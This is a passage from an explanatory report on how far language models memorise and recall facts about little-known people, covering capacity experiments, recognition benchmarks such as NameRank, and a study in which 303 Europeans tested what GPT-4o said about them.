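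Most people have too little text about them online for a model to learn about them reliably, and the model also needs its weights for grammar, code, other languages and facts about everything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Even a model with room for Hollerbeck's details may use it for information that appears more often.

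### When other people take up the space

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well a model learns about some people when most of its training text describes others. An eighth of the text described a group that the model was supposed to learn, and the rest described people from a separate pool of 100 million. Each person in the first group appeared 100 times, but in the researchers' examples, people from the pool appeared only 0.05 to 0.2 times each on average.

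The model learned almost nothing about the people in the pool, but their biographies, which the researchers call "junk" data, reduced its capacity for facts about the first group to about a twentieth of what it had been without them. In a real web crawl, someone like Hollerbeck has more in common with the people in the pool than with the first group.

Longer training largely restored capacity for the first group. After 300 appearances, it was a third of what 100 appearances had achieved without the extra biographies, and after 1,000 it was only 1.3 times lower. In the web-text experiments, however, 3,000 appearances were not enough. The knapsack explanation can account for both results. Storing someone who appears once lowers the error very little, so people who appear hundreds of times should eventually get the space. But ordinary web text contains many patterns that are more useful than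 a rare biography, however long training lasts. Adding more passes therefore makes up for too little training, but doesn't change which information finally takes up the space.

When the extra biographies instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, the model learned the first group as quickly as it did without them. The facts about those 1,000 people contain fewer than 50,000 bits in total, at 47.6 bits each, and would fit in about 24,000 weights. Thousands more articles about the same celebrity might likewise use little of the capacity a model has for facts about other people, but millions of pages about different strangers could use a lot.

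Labelling the text can reduce this loss of capacity. When the researchers put a special token before every biography in the first group, the loss after 100 appearances fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They suggest that developers could similarly add the website's domain name to each page, so that training can favour sites rich in facts. This would probably improve recall of facts from Wikipedia more than facts from, for example, a county water authority's website.

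### Looking for the threshold in real models

The researchers who mixed biographies into web text also looked for the threshold in existing model families, which train on undisclosed mixtures of real text. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Its creators randomly sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, such as people's occupations and the directors of films, and turned them into questions with fixed templates. PopQA's creators measured each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views.

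For each model, the researchers estimated how popular a subject had to be before the model could answer questions about it reliably. Within a model family, this threshold fell as models became larger, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the formula predicts.

The first results on PopQA were much less encouraging for rare subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights answered 15% and 16% correctly, and a version of GPT-3 answered 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concluded that increasing model size would lower the popularity threshold for recall, but probably not far into the long tail at practical sizes. These percentages are out of date because current models are much stronger, but the gap between popular and rare subjects is consistent with a threshold that falls as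 models grow.

Models probably get some PopQA answers right by guessing from names. They did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure. Popularity affected accuracy much more on questions about occupations, authors and directors, which are harder to guess.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often people are mentioned in training text, because a television series can lead a million people to an old article without adding much new text about its subject. Everyone in PopQA also has a Wikidata entry, so even the least popular people in the dataset are likely to be better documented than Hollerbeck.

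### A step or a slope

Evidence from larger models suggests that recall often improves gradually. Smith and colleagues tested 38 models, including 16 of known size with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used software to check the titles, authors, years and other details against public databases. Their score also took into account whether each reference was relevant. For the 16 models, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

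quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation between results.

Recall improved gradually with model size. The Llama model with 8 billion weights produced 30% fully correct references, compared with 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many references were only partly correct. A model might name a real article but give the wrong year or journal, so it had learned only part of the information.

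This is good evidence against a single sharp threshold for all facts, but each fact could still have its own. Papers on the same topic differ widely in how often other texts cite them. If models start to recall each reference at a different size, average recall will still rise smoothly. Consistent with this, the references that models got right had a median citation count of 2,419 for the Llama model with 8 billion weights and 806 for the one with 405 billion, so the larger model could recall less famous papers.

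The study also cannot confirm the slope of 1.152, because S counts works on a topic, not mentions of one reference, and a new paper on climate change may not cite the paper in question. In the study's formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having more than 1,000 times fewer works, while the slope implies a factor of 14 for mentions. The researchers also had no access to the models' training text, and say that a controlled experiment would be needed to show that frequency causes the difference.

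Controlled experiments are a stricter test because they can give a whole group of facts the same frequency. In the small models that Lu and Zhang trained, recall rose steeply with the number of appearances, but without a sudden jump. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They inserted 2,048 invented facts, each in many different wordings, into the web text used to pretrain their models. In models trained on one language, they varied the number of appearances, and accuracy rose from chance roughly in line with the logarithm of that number.

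Their test used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer after learning only enough to make the right option slightly more probable than the others. Producing a birth date from a name requires learning far more. The facts also varied in content, while the biographies in the mixing experiments all had the same form. Some real facts are also partly predictable. "Hydrologist" is a reasonable guess for someone who works at a water authority, so it takes less space to store than a random occupation would. Differences like these could produce a gradual rise in accuracy instead of a sharp jump.

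For these reasons, the critical frequency is better understood as a range over which recall becomes likely than as a fixed number of mentions. The models that Christoph and colleagues compared differed mainly on rare facts, which would make sense if the range starts at a different frequency for each model. Hollerbeck's birth date is mentioned only once, which is probably well below the range for most models.

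Mentions in different languages may not add up to a higher frequency either. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two languages at once and measured how much a mention in one language helped when the question was in the other. For a model with 360 million weights trained on Arabic and English, a mention in the other language was worth only about 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, averaged over both directions. For Russian and English, the figure was 1.9%. A model with 7 billion weights reached only 5.9%.

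This happened largely because the languages used different tokens. The researchers made two artificial copies of English that were identical except for their token numbers, and no knowledge passed between them. When the researchers tied together half of each matching pair of token representations, a mention in one copy became worth 82.7% as much as a mention in the other.

German and English share an alphabet, so Hollerbeck's name could have the same tokens in both languages, and a German article about her might help a model answer an English question more than these figures suggest. A Russian newspaper article that spelled her name in Cyrillic would probably add very little to what a model could recall about her in English.

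## Testing which names current models recognise

Nobody outside the company that trained a model like GPT-5.5 can count how often a name appears in its training text, but researchers can ask such models about thousands of names and check which ones they recognise. Li and Shi did this in July 2026 to produce NameRank, their recognition score from 0 to 1. They tested 36 models, 20 from Western developers and 16 from Chinese ones, on 4,685 people and things, including mathematicians, chefs, podcasts and software projects.

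### One question about each name

Each prompt added a short hint to the name. For Hollerbeck, the hint might be "who is a hydrologist at a county water authority". The hints left out works and dates, though for prize winners and medallists they gave the award and the year, and little else.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers using a reference profile of each person. It gave no credit for facts that a model could guess or take from the hint, and it could credit other facts only if it could confirm them from the profile or its own knowledge. If a model recalled Hollerbeck's race time but the profile left it out, the answer would probably get no credit. NameRank may therefore understate what models know about obscure people.

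A score of 0.25 means that nine of the 36 models earned credit. Li and Shi used 45 invented people and things to check whether models could earn credit by guessing. Only invented papers scored above 0.02, reaching 0.06 because a descriptive title makes a paper's content easier to guess. The invented people had names with no search results, so this check doesn't show how often the judge gives credit for a fact about a real person with the same name.

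### Researchers, medallists and names on a list

These are the average scores for some of the groups of people:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000 to 2023 | 0.98 |
| Originators of named machine-learning methods | 0.65 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
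| Authors listed on the technical report for DeepSeek-V3 | 0.10 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

The working researchers came from OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly works, and each had between 500 and 30,000 citations. The Olympiad is a contest for school students. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks. On average, about 14 of the 36 models recognised a working researcher, four recognised a medallist and three recognised someone from the system card.

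The exact scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the same answers, the researchers' score fell from 0.42 to 0.18, the medallists' from 0.12 to 0.03 and the system card authors' from 0.07 to zero. The order of the groups stayed the same. The stricter judge lowered the researchers' score more than that of software projects, which fell from 0.88 to 0.73, although Li and Shi describe the drop as fairly uniform.

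The original judge also applied a stricter rule to the medallists. It could credit only facts in their reference profiles or major, well-documented achievements, because Li and Shi didn't trust its memory of individual contestants. This may explain part of the gap between medallists and researchers.

### A named work or a place on a list

Li and Shi argue that models recognise people through named works, such as a software tool or a method, more than through titles, medals or places on a list. People who write about a tool often name its maker and give facts about them, whereas a long list of authors repeats a name with hardly any facts attached. This fits the earlier finding by Gottesman and colleagues that passages naming both the person and the answer predict accuracy better than passages naming the person alone.

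In 7 of 10 pairs of a work and its creator, more models recognised the work. FlashAttention, a method for running transformers faster, scored 0.94, while its creator Tri Dao scored 0.72. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator Jiayi Weng 0.22. Models often linked a work and its creator in only one direction. Answers about Aman Sanger always mentioned the coding tool Cursor, which he helped create, but answers about Cursor never mentioned him.

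The choice of pairs may explain much of this. A commenter in the discussion of Ye's *NameRank the model knows your project not you* points out that anyone who selects a well-known work should expect its maker to be less well known, an example of regression to the mean. A fairer comparison would choose people first and then pick one of their works at random, since someone may have made ten tools, nine of which nobody remembers. The commenter also notes that models probably know any given actor better than every film that actor has made. In one of the 10 pairs, the person scored much higher than the work, with Mira Murati at 0.78 and her company, Thinking Machines Lab, at 0.17.

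Selection also affects the comparison between researchers and medallists. A researcher with at least 500 citations has published work that others discuss. Medallists qualified as teenagers, and some may never have published anything. The gap therefore doesn't show that a medal adds less than a paper to the chance that a model recognises someone with the same career.

Li and Shi partly avoided this problem by testing all 103 medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad, so later success played no part in who was included. Gold medallists averaged 0.104, silver medallists 0.026 and bronze medallists 0.019. Twenty-eight of the 49 bronze medallists were not recognised by any model. The best-recognised person, at 0.39, had become a computer vision professor at Stanford, and Bojie Li himself, a bronze medallist, scored 0.22. The ten lowest-ranked gold medallists scored little higher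 than the ten highest-ranked silver medallists (0.078 and 0.053), so medal colour probably made little difference by itself. But the groups are too small to rule out a modest effect, and only five people scored above 0.2.

Other results fit the account less well. People who wrote foundational papers averaged 0.45, about the same as a sample of ordinary researchers in that run (0.46). A famous work seems to help only when other texts keep linking it to the person's name. The 80 system card authors may have scored low partly because they all had the same hint, which did little to identify any one of them. However, models trained after the card came out recognised them no more often than earlier models did, so being listed on it evidently added very little.

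Li and Shi also tested whether naming the work in the hint helped models recognise its maker. Across 11 people, the average change was −0.01. *A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* (2026), written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that this did help for Ye, the developer who created FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews. With an ordinary hint, 14 of 37 models recognised Ye, but with "the creator of FSRS" in the hint, 28 did.

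The increase has two plausible explanations. The project's name may help a model recall facts about Ye by giving it a second starting point for its lookup. Or a model that knows FSRS may add true details about the algorithm, which the judge then counts as knowledge of Ye. Of the 37 models, 31 recognised FSRS, but only ten named Ye when asked about it. Ye's English name, Chinese name and online handle each led some models to recognise him, but few connected all three.

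Popularity with users isn't enough for a name to be recognised either. Li and Shi tested a website that monitored US visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million. It scored 0.39, half the score of nanoGPT, a small code project with far fewer users. People told each other what the site did but seldom used its name. Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of the account, in which a named work is a common way for someone's name to be mentioned often alongside facts about them.

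### Citations, common names and busy fields

Li had studied the recognition of researchers in an earlier benchmark, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. It contains 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, including 345 about computer scientists. For each of these, a model had to name the person's area of research and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. The results come from 140 models:

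| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 36 | 7% |
| 100 to 499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500 to 999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Recognition rises steadily with citation count, but the count predicts little about an individual researcher. Citation count and h-index (the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition rates. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 had rates below 25%.

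Common names make recognition harder. After controlling for citations, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time and those with unusual names 44.6% of the time. Many different Chinese names have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a great many people share a name like "Wei Zhang". But database errors may exaggerate the difference. In a check of 20 researchers, OpenAlex had credited some with tens of thousands of citations that belonged to namesakes in chemistry, medicine or atmospheric science. These errors make it look as if models fail to recognise highly cited researchers, when those researchers actually have fewer citations.

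Recognition also varies by field of research. The 43 programming-language researchers averaged 2,596 citations and a recognition rate of 43.7%. The 32 computer architects had more citations on average (3,151) but a recognition rate of only 17.9%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes such gaps to some fields producing many more tutorials, blog posts and course pages that repeat researchers' names. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much of this text each field has.

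Recognition also varies with gender and place. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o on 100,000 physicists and found that recognition rose with citations but remained uneven across gender and geography. In NameRank, computer science faculty with typically male first names scored 0.085 higher than those with typically female ones. This comparison leaves out many people with East Asian names, because the software that inferred gender couldn't classify most of those names. Faculty at MIT and Berkeley also scored higher than faculty with similar citation counts at UC San Diego and UC Irvine.

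### Confidence and accuracy

Anyone can try a simpler test on the website In the Weights, which opened in June 2026. Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson built it, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. The site's explanation of its method, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights*, says that it asks 13 models who a name refers to. Each model can suggest up to ten people, with a short description and a confidence level for each. The site groups similar descriptions and calculates a score from the average strength of recognition, plus a bonus for the number of models that recognised the person. The highest score was 996, for names like Mozart, and two of The Decoder's journalists scored 175 and 262.

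An analysis called *Who's in the weights?* used the site to test how well models recognise 291 people, from household names to obscure figures. For the 185 people whose Wikipedia page views it plots, models tended to be more confident about those with more views, but only loosely, as they recognised some rarely viewed people well and others poorly. In NameRank, page views correlated strongly with recognition among actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but hardly at all among working researchers (0.05). Page views are only a rough guide to how much text mentions someone.

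One model's confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 across the people in the analysis, while another's averaged about 18. The models' rankings of who was more familiar were more alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two models, though the smallest model's ranking barely matched the others.

The site's scores are based on the models' own confidence, and a model can be confident about a biography it has invented, so an average confidence of 90 doesn't mean that a model is right 90% of the time. In NameRank, about a third of the answers other than "unknown" earned no credit. Some were too general, but others were fluent biographies of the wrong person, and a few models almost never answered "unknown". When the judge counted only true facts, the choice of model explained 9% of the variation in results, compared with 56% for the choice of person or thing.

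For someone who looks up their own name on the site, the descriptions are therefore more informative than the score. If models from different companies all mentioned heather honey, that would be much better evidence of recall than if they all called Hollerbeck a German scientist. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models from different companies hardly ever gave the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts.

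The 291-person analysis also compared German footballers who had unique names with equally famous ones who shared a name with several notable people. Models were only slightly less confident about those with shared names, a much smaller effect than the halving of recognition among researchers with common East Asian names. The two results measure different things, since the site gives no role hint and a model may be just as confident when it identifies the wrong footballer. A name shared by a few notable people is also much less ambiguous than one shared by thousands.

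A model can also score low because it declines to answer, even if it has stored the facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of all questions correctly and the newer Opus 4.8 only 61.9%. But Opus 4.8 declined to answer more often, so it may have stored just as many facts. Comparisons of recognition between models therefore partly measure how readily each one declines to answer.

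Newer and larger models also score higher. For each additional year of training text, average NameRank scores were about 0.24 higher for working researchers, 0.07 higher for Olympiad medallists and 0.02 higher for the system card authors. Newer models are more capable in general, so the extra text may not be the main reason. In the earlier benchmark, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised overall accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

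### Can models judge what they know?

Researchers could simply ask models which people they can recall if the answers were reliable. Li and Shi tested whether they are, using 400 real people and things and 30 invented ones. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two names at a time and asked which one the model knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither.

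The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which is also used to rank chess players. It gives every name a strength s so that

P(A chosen over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

matches the observed choices as closely as possible. If one name has three times the strength of another, the model should choose it in three out of four comparisons. The version in this study also allows for ties.

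The three rankings combined had a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for each ranking alone. The models chose an invented name over a name they knew in only 1 of 684 pairs. When a pair contained two real names, only one of which the model had recognised in the main test, the model chose that name in 63 to 74% of cases and the other in 9 to 14%. In most of the remaining cases, it chose neither.

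Li and Shi conclude that models report how famous a name is, not how much they know about it. The three models' rankings agreed closely with each other, with correlations of about 0.90, but had almost no correlation with how well each model answered questions about the names it knew. This second comparison is weak because it measured how much of the reference profile an answer covered, which depends on how detailed the profile was. Li and Shi warn against using that measure to compare depth of knowledge between names.

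A better test uses pairs in which a model had recognised the less famous name but not the more famous one. In these pairs, the models claimed to know the more famous name better at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the less famous name 65% of the time, and the other two models did so 36% of the time. They abstained in most of the other cases. These results suggest some self-knowledge, but they come from only 14 to 69 pairs per model.

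### How far these groups are from private people

The working researchers are less public than the people in most earlier tests, since 92% have no Wikipedia article. But each has at least 500 citations, and each citation puts their name in another document. The group most like Hollerbeck is probably the 36 computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations, whom models recognised 7% of the time. But even they work in a field whose members publish a lot online, while her doctoral thesis may have only a few citations.

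Official results and a public database list the bronze medallists' names, schools and scores, yet no model recognised more than half of them. Hollerbeck, with five mentions, would probably score close to zero.

A model that recognised Hollerbeck's name might still know only one thing about her. NameRank gives the same credit for knowing about a heather honey prize as for knowing a full life story. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found a similar limit for prominent institutions and places, where models gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right founding or opening year in only 47%. So recognising her name would be weak evidence that a model could recall her birth date.

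The method also excludes the most private people, because the judge needs a reference profile of verifiable facts. For a retired bus driver with no web presence, the researchers would have no published facts to use. To test what models say about such people, researchers would need to get the true answers from another source, such as the people themselves.

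## What GPT-4o said about 303 ordinary Europeans

In a study released in February 2026, Staufer and Morehouse had 303 adults in 19 EU countries test GPT-4o on their own names. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study is the most direct evidence of what a model gets right about people with no public profile, because the participants checked the answers themselves. However, the test gave the model the first two characters of each true answer, which makes the high scores hard to interpret.

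### How the probe works

Participants used LMP2, a browser tool built for the study. Each person entered a full name, chose three traits from a list of 50 and typed the true values. The tool turned each trait into sentences with an unfinished last word and told GPT-4o to output only the corrected word. It used up to five wordings per trait because a small change in wording can change a model's answer.

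Suppose Katrin Hollerbeck, a hydrologist, uses the tool to test her occupation. Her browser sends only the first two letters of "hydrologist", so one prompt is "Katrin Hollerbeck's occupation is hy". The tool also sends the sentence with 20 random endings, such as "po" or "ek". It does this for five wordings of the sentence, for a total of 105 prompts. Five of them contain the start of the true answer.

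The tool then ranks the words that GPT-4o produced:

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c(max) + 0.05 × p(v)

Here c(v) is the number of prompts that produced the word v, and c(max) is the count for the most frequent word. The term p(v) is the average probability GPT-4o gave to v, minus the probability it gave when "Person" replaced the name. This subtraction should remove default answers, but p(v) makes up only 5% of the score and so hardly affects the ranking.

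Participants saw the top five words and marked whether the first was right. They also saw a confidence figure, which is high when one word dominates the results.

The method is roundabout because commercial chat services report probabilities only for text their models generate, so a tester can't submit a complete sentence about Hollerbeck and ask how probable it is. Staufer and colleagues describe the fragments as a pragmatic way around this limit. They add that some readers mistook the fragments for a privacy measure, although the company running the model still received every name.

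### Famous and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse first checked the method on eight models, using 100 famous people for each trait and the 100 invented names. Most models were clearly more confident about the famous people. GPT-4o's confidence was usually close to 1 for them and around 0.2 to 0.3 for the invented names. Its confidence for the 303 participants later ranged widely, with one peak at the low end and another at the high end.

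For the famous people, Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of answers that were right) with the share of true values found. Ministral 8B had the lowest score, 0.16.

The check shows that the tool can detect when a model consistently connects something with a name, though the connection may still be false. For example, GPT-4o's average confidence about famous people's net worth was 0.85, but its precision was 1%.

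Some of the accuracy figures for famous people are also doubtful, because software marked the answers. One of its two rules ignored numbers, and the other accepted any answer that a text-comparison model rated as close enough to the truth. By this standard, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A gave the right phone number 86 to 91% of the time, which is hard to believe. The software probably accepted wrong numbers because they looked like phone numbers. The same problem could affect dates of birth. It doesn't affect the main study, where participants marked the answers themselves.

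### What GPT-4o got right

Participants judged 45% of GPT-4o's top guesses to be correct. The table shows 22 of the 47 traits that at least one person chose:

| Trait | Answers judged | Top guess right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 107 | 101 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 43 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 | 72% |
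| Hair colour | 43 | 31 | 72% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Blood type | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Weight | 41 | 10 | 24% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Employer | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Handedness | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| Date of birth | 45 | 2 | 4% |
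| Height | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Father's name | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's full results table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some traits, such as 74% for eye colour. For gender, citizenship and date of birth, the published percentages also imply one or two more answers than there were people who chose those traits.

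The 45% average depends heavily on what people chose to test. Gender, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour account for about a third of the answers and nearly two thirds of the correct ones. On the other traits combined, GPT-4o was right about 26% of the time.

The paper's headline finding is that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 traits. These include awards received, which only three people tested, and the number of people someone has killed, for which 0 is nearly always the correct answer.

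Base rates matter for the other traits too. About 62% of the participants were men, so always answering "male" would have been right about 62% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 94% of the time. For sexual orientation, always answering "heterosexual" might have matched GPT-4o's 84%. For handedness, GPT-4o did much worse than always answering "right-handed" would have, since about nine in ten people are right-handed. It often answers "ambidextrous".

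### Signs of recall and signs of guessing

Having a rare name made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. The model was right 45.6% of the time for participants who called their name rare and 50.0% for those who called it common. If it had recalled facts about these people, a rare name should have helped, because fewer other people would share it.

The background a name suggests mattered much more. GPT-4o answered correctly 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the others. Inferring answers from names would produce this kind of gap.

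GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the rest. This seems to favour recall, but roughly half the gap can be explained by which traits were online. People are more likely to have posted some traits than others, and gender, the easiest to guess, was online for 87% of those who tested it. An estimate from the published counts shows that if being online made no difference within any trait, GPT-4o would still have got about 54% of the online facts and 39% of the others right.

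The rest could reflect some recall. If so, recall rarely helped with facts about people's careers. Of the 30 participants who tested their occupation, 25 said that it was online, yet GPT-4o got only two right. It was right about eye colour in 72% of cases, although only a third of the participants who tested theirs said that it was online.

Comparing the participants with famous people supports the same conclusion, although the scoring methods differ. GPT-4o's precision dropped most for facts that a name doesn't suggest. On native language, it was 92% for famous people and 77% for participants. On occupation, it fell from 61% to 7%, and on fathers' names from 54% to 0% (none of eight).

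### Comparing a name with its lookalikes

WikiMem, an earlier method that LMP2 builds on, separates recall from name-based inference better. Staufer developed it to find out which personal facts a model would need to forget if someone asked for their data to be erased. It covers 243 traits from Wikidata and works on open models, where a tester can measure the probability of any sentence.

For each person and trait, WikiMem ranks the true value against 100 values taken from other people, using 11 wordings. It adjusts for a generic subject ("This person") and for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. With the weighting that Staufer chose, the generic subject cancels out, and the ranking depends on

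s(v) = log P(v | name) − average log P(v | similar names)

A high score means the real name makes the value v more probable than lookalike names do. "Ketran Hollarbeck" suggests a German speaker almost as strongly as the real spelling does, so the true answer "German" would score close to zero. A misspelling shouldn't suggest "hydrologist", so that answer would score highly if the model had learned Hollerbeck's occupation.

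Staufer tested 15 models on five common traits of 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known and half less so. In Llama 3.1 8B, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of the wordings for the well-known group and 22.4% for the less-known group. The rate depends a lot on how strict the test is. When one successful wording out of 11 was enough, more than 80% of the facts about the well-known people counted as known.

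Even the lesser-known group had entries in a public database, so 22.4% is probably too high for someone like Hollerbeck. The correction for similar names is also imperfect, because a scrambled name may lose some of the clues in the original.

LMP2 leaves out the comparison with similar names. Staufer and Morehouse ran both methods on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the 100 well-known people from WikiMem:

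| Trait | WikiMem | LMP2's method |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 5.6% | 53.9% |
| Country of citizenship | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Languages spoken | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Place of birth | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Occupation | 77.6% | 64.8% |

WikiMem gives its lowest scores to the traits that a name suggests most clearly. Staufer suggested that safety training caused the low score for gender, but a simpler explanation is that "Katrin" and its misspellings all suggest a woman, so WikiMem's correction removes that clue. LMP2 keeps such clues and counts guesses based on them as successes, which helps explain why gender and native language scored near the top for the 303 participants.

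The two methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of names. LMP2 supplies the start of the answer, which could raise the scores for gender, citizenship and languages. This can't explain the lower scores for place of birth and occupation, which Staufer and Morehouse attribute to LMP2's greater sensitivity to wording.

### What two letters give away

The first two letters of an answer can reveal almost all of it when a trait has few possible values, as "fe" does for female and "ga" for gay. They may also leave few options for a place of birth. Llama correctly completed "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi" with "Mikkeli", but the name is recognisably Finnish and few Finnish towns start with those letters.

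The random endings should offset this hint by suggesting other answers, but for some traits they can't. The tool builds them from a consonant and a vowel, in either order, or from two vowels, but never from two consonants. Brown, blue, green and grey all start with two consonants, so only the ending from the participant's own answer can match one of these colours.

Whether the hint has an effect depends on how GPT-4o responds to the 100 prompts with random endings. If its answers fit the letters, they will vary widely, and five prompts ending in "bl" could be enough to make "blue" rank first. If it usually answers "brown" regardless of the letters, "brown" will rank first and the hint will have no effect.

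Some results show that the hint often fails to produce the right answer. Anyone who typed "O+" as their blood type had sent the complete answer, yet GPT-4o got 6 of 15 blood types right, about as many as it would get by always naming a common type. Two digits also give the full weight of anyone between 10 and 99 kilograms, but GPT-4o was right for 10 of 41 people. The random endings for weights are also two-digit numbers, so they suggest other weights just as strongly.

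The hint alone can't explain the native-language result either. Portugal and Poland supplied some of the largest groups of participants, and "Po" fits both Portuguese and Polish. To choose between them, GPT-4o would have needed a clue from the name.

Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random endings from none to 50, and Llama's overall score stayed between 53% and 54%. This shows that 20 random endings work as well as 50. But every run included the true letters, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of including them. A control would leave them out and count how many answers remain correct.

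The letters make the low scores more informative than the high ones. "Hy" narrows Hollerbeck's occupation to a handful of jobs, yet GPT-4o still failed for 28 of the 30 people who tested their occupation. Some of these failures may come from the format, because asking for a corrected last word often reduces a longer answer to one word, such as "New" for New York. That could lower the scores for multi-word employer names and job titles.

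The prompt also contained nothing about the person except the name and the trait. GPT-4o might recall more about Hollerbeck if the prompt mentioned her county or employer, as the hints in NameRank did.

### The argument from blue eyes

Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o did more than give the most common answer, because its accuracy stayed fairly high for less common values such as blue eyes, and for gay and lesbian participants. They call the analysis exploratory and accept that clues from names may have contributed to that accuracy.

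The argument rules out a model that always gives the same answer, but it is weaker than it looks because the tool, to protect privacy, never stored participants' true values. The researchers knew only what GPT-4o answered and whether the participant marked it correct, so they could group people only by the model's answer. Even if most of its "blue" answers were correct, they couldn't tell how many blue-eyed people it got wrong.

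Guessing from names could explain part of the result for eye colour, but this is much less plausible for sexual orientation. A first name usually indicates gender, but it is very weak evidence of whether someone is gay.

Recall is possible, since 27 of the 61 people who tested their sexual orientation said it was online. But it would be odd for GPT-4o to have learned that about ordinary people while almost never recalling their occupation, which is online more often. The letters are a better explanation, because "ga" and "le" leave few alternatives to gay and lesbian. These groups are small, so this is a reason to distrust the high score but doesn't prove that the letters caused it.

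### Choosing the traits and marking the answers

Participants could choose which traits to test, and they mostly avoided sensitive ones. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern, but only four of the 303 participants tested their phone number and nine a medical condition. GPT-4o failed all four phone number tests. Four tests are too few to show how often it would reveal a phone number, though the earlier studies of email addresses and phone numbers also found that models seldom produce one from a name alone.

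Other traits have the same problem. For employers, one answer out of seven was correct, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 58%. For dates of birth, two out of 45 were correct, and the interval runs from about 0.5% to 15%.

Those two dates would be the best evidence of recall in the study if GPT-4o had produced them in full. Even if the first two digits supplied the day of the month, the chance of guessing the rest would be roughly 1 in 1,150. However, the tool often shortened dates as well as names, and participants decided for themselves what counted as correct, so some may have accepted a partial date.

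The sample also doesn't represent Europe. Its average age was 33, and people who take paid online surveys may have posted more about themselves than others have. It included 105 people recruited because they used AI every day, although their results were very similar to those of the other 198.

### What participants wanted

Most people were not upset by what they saw, and the most common reaction was neutral. Participants called 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. For correct outputs, the share called a violation was only slightly higher, at 5%. Sexual orientation caused more concern than most traits, with six of the 61 people who tested it reporting a violation.

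Even so, 72% wanted language models to erase or correct their personal data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to request this from organisations that hold their data. Many participants said the information belonged to them or that someone might misuse it. One wanted it deleted because it might be "riddled with errors".

A search engine can comply by removing a link from its results, but a model has no such entry to delete. If it inferred Hollerbeck's native language from her name, removing her five pages from its training text wouldn't stop it from making the same guess. Staufer and Morehouse recommend that policymakers treat consistent answers about a named person as personal data, whether or not they are true. A wrong answer that the model keeps repeating may matter more to that person than a correct one.

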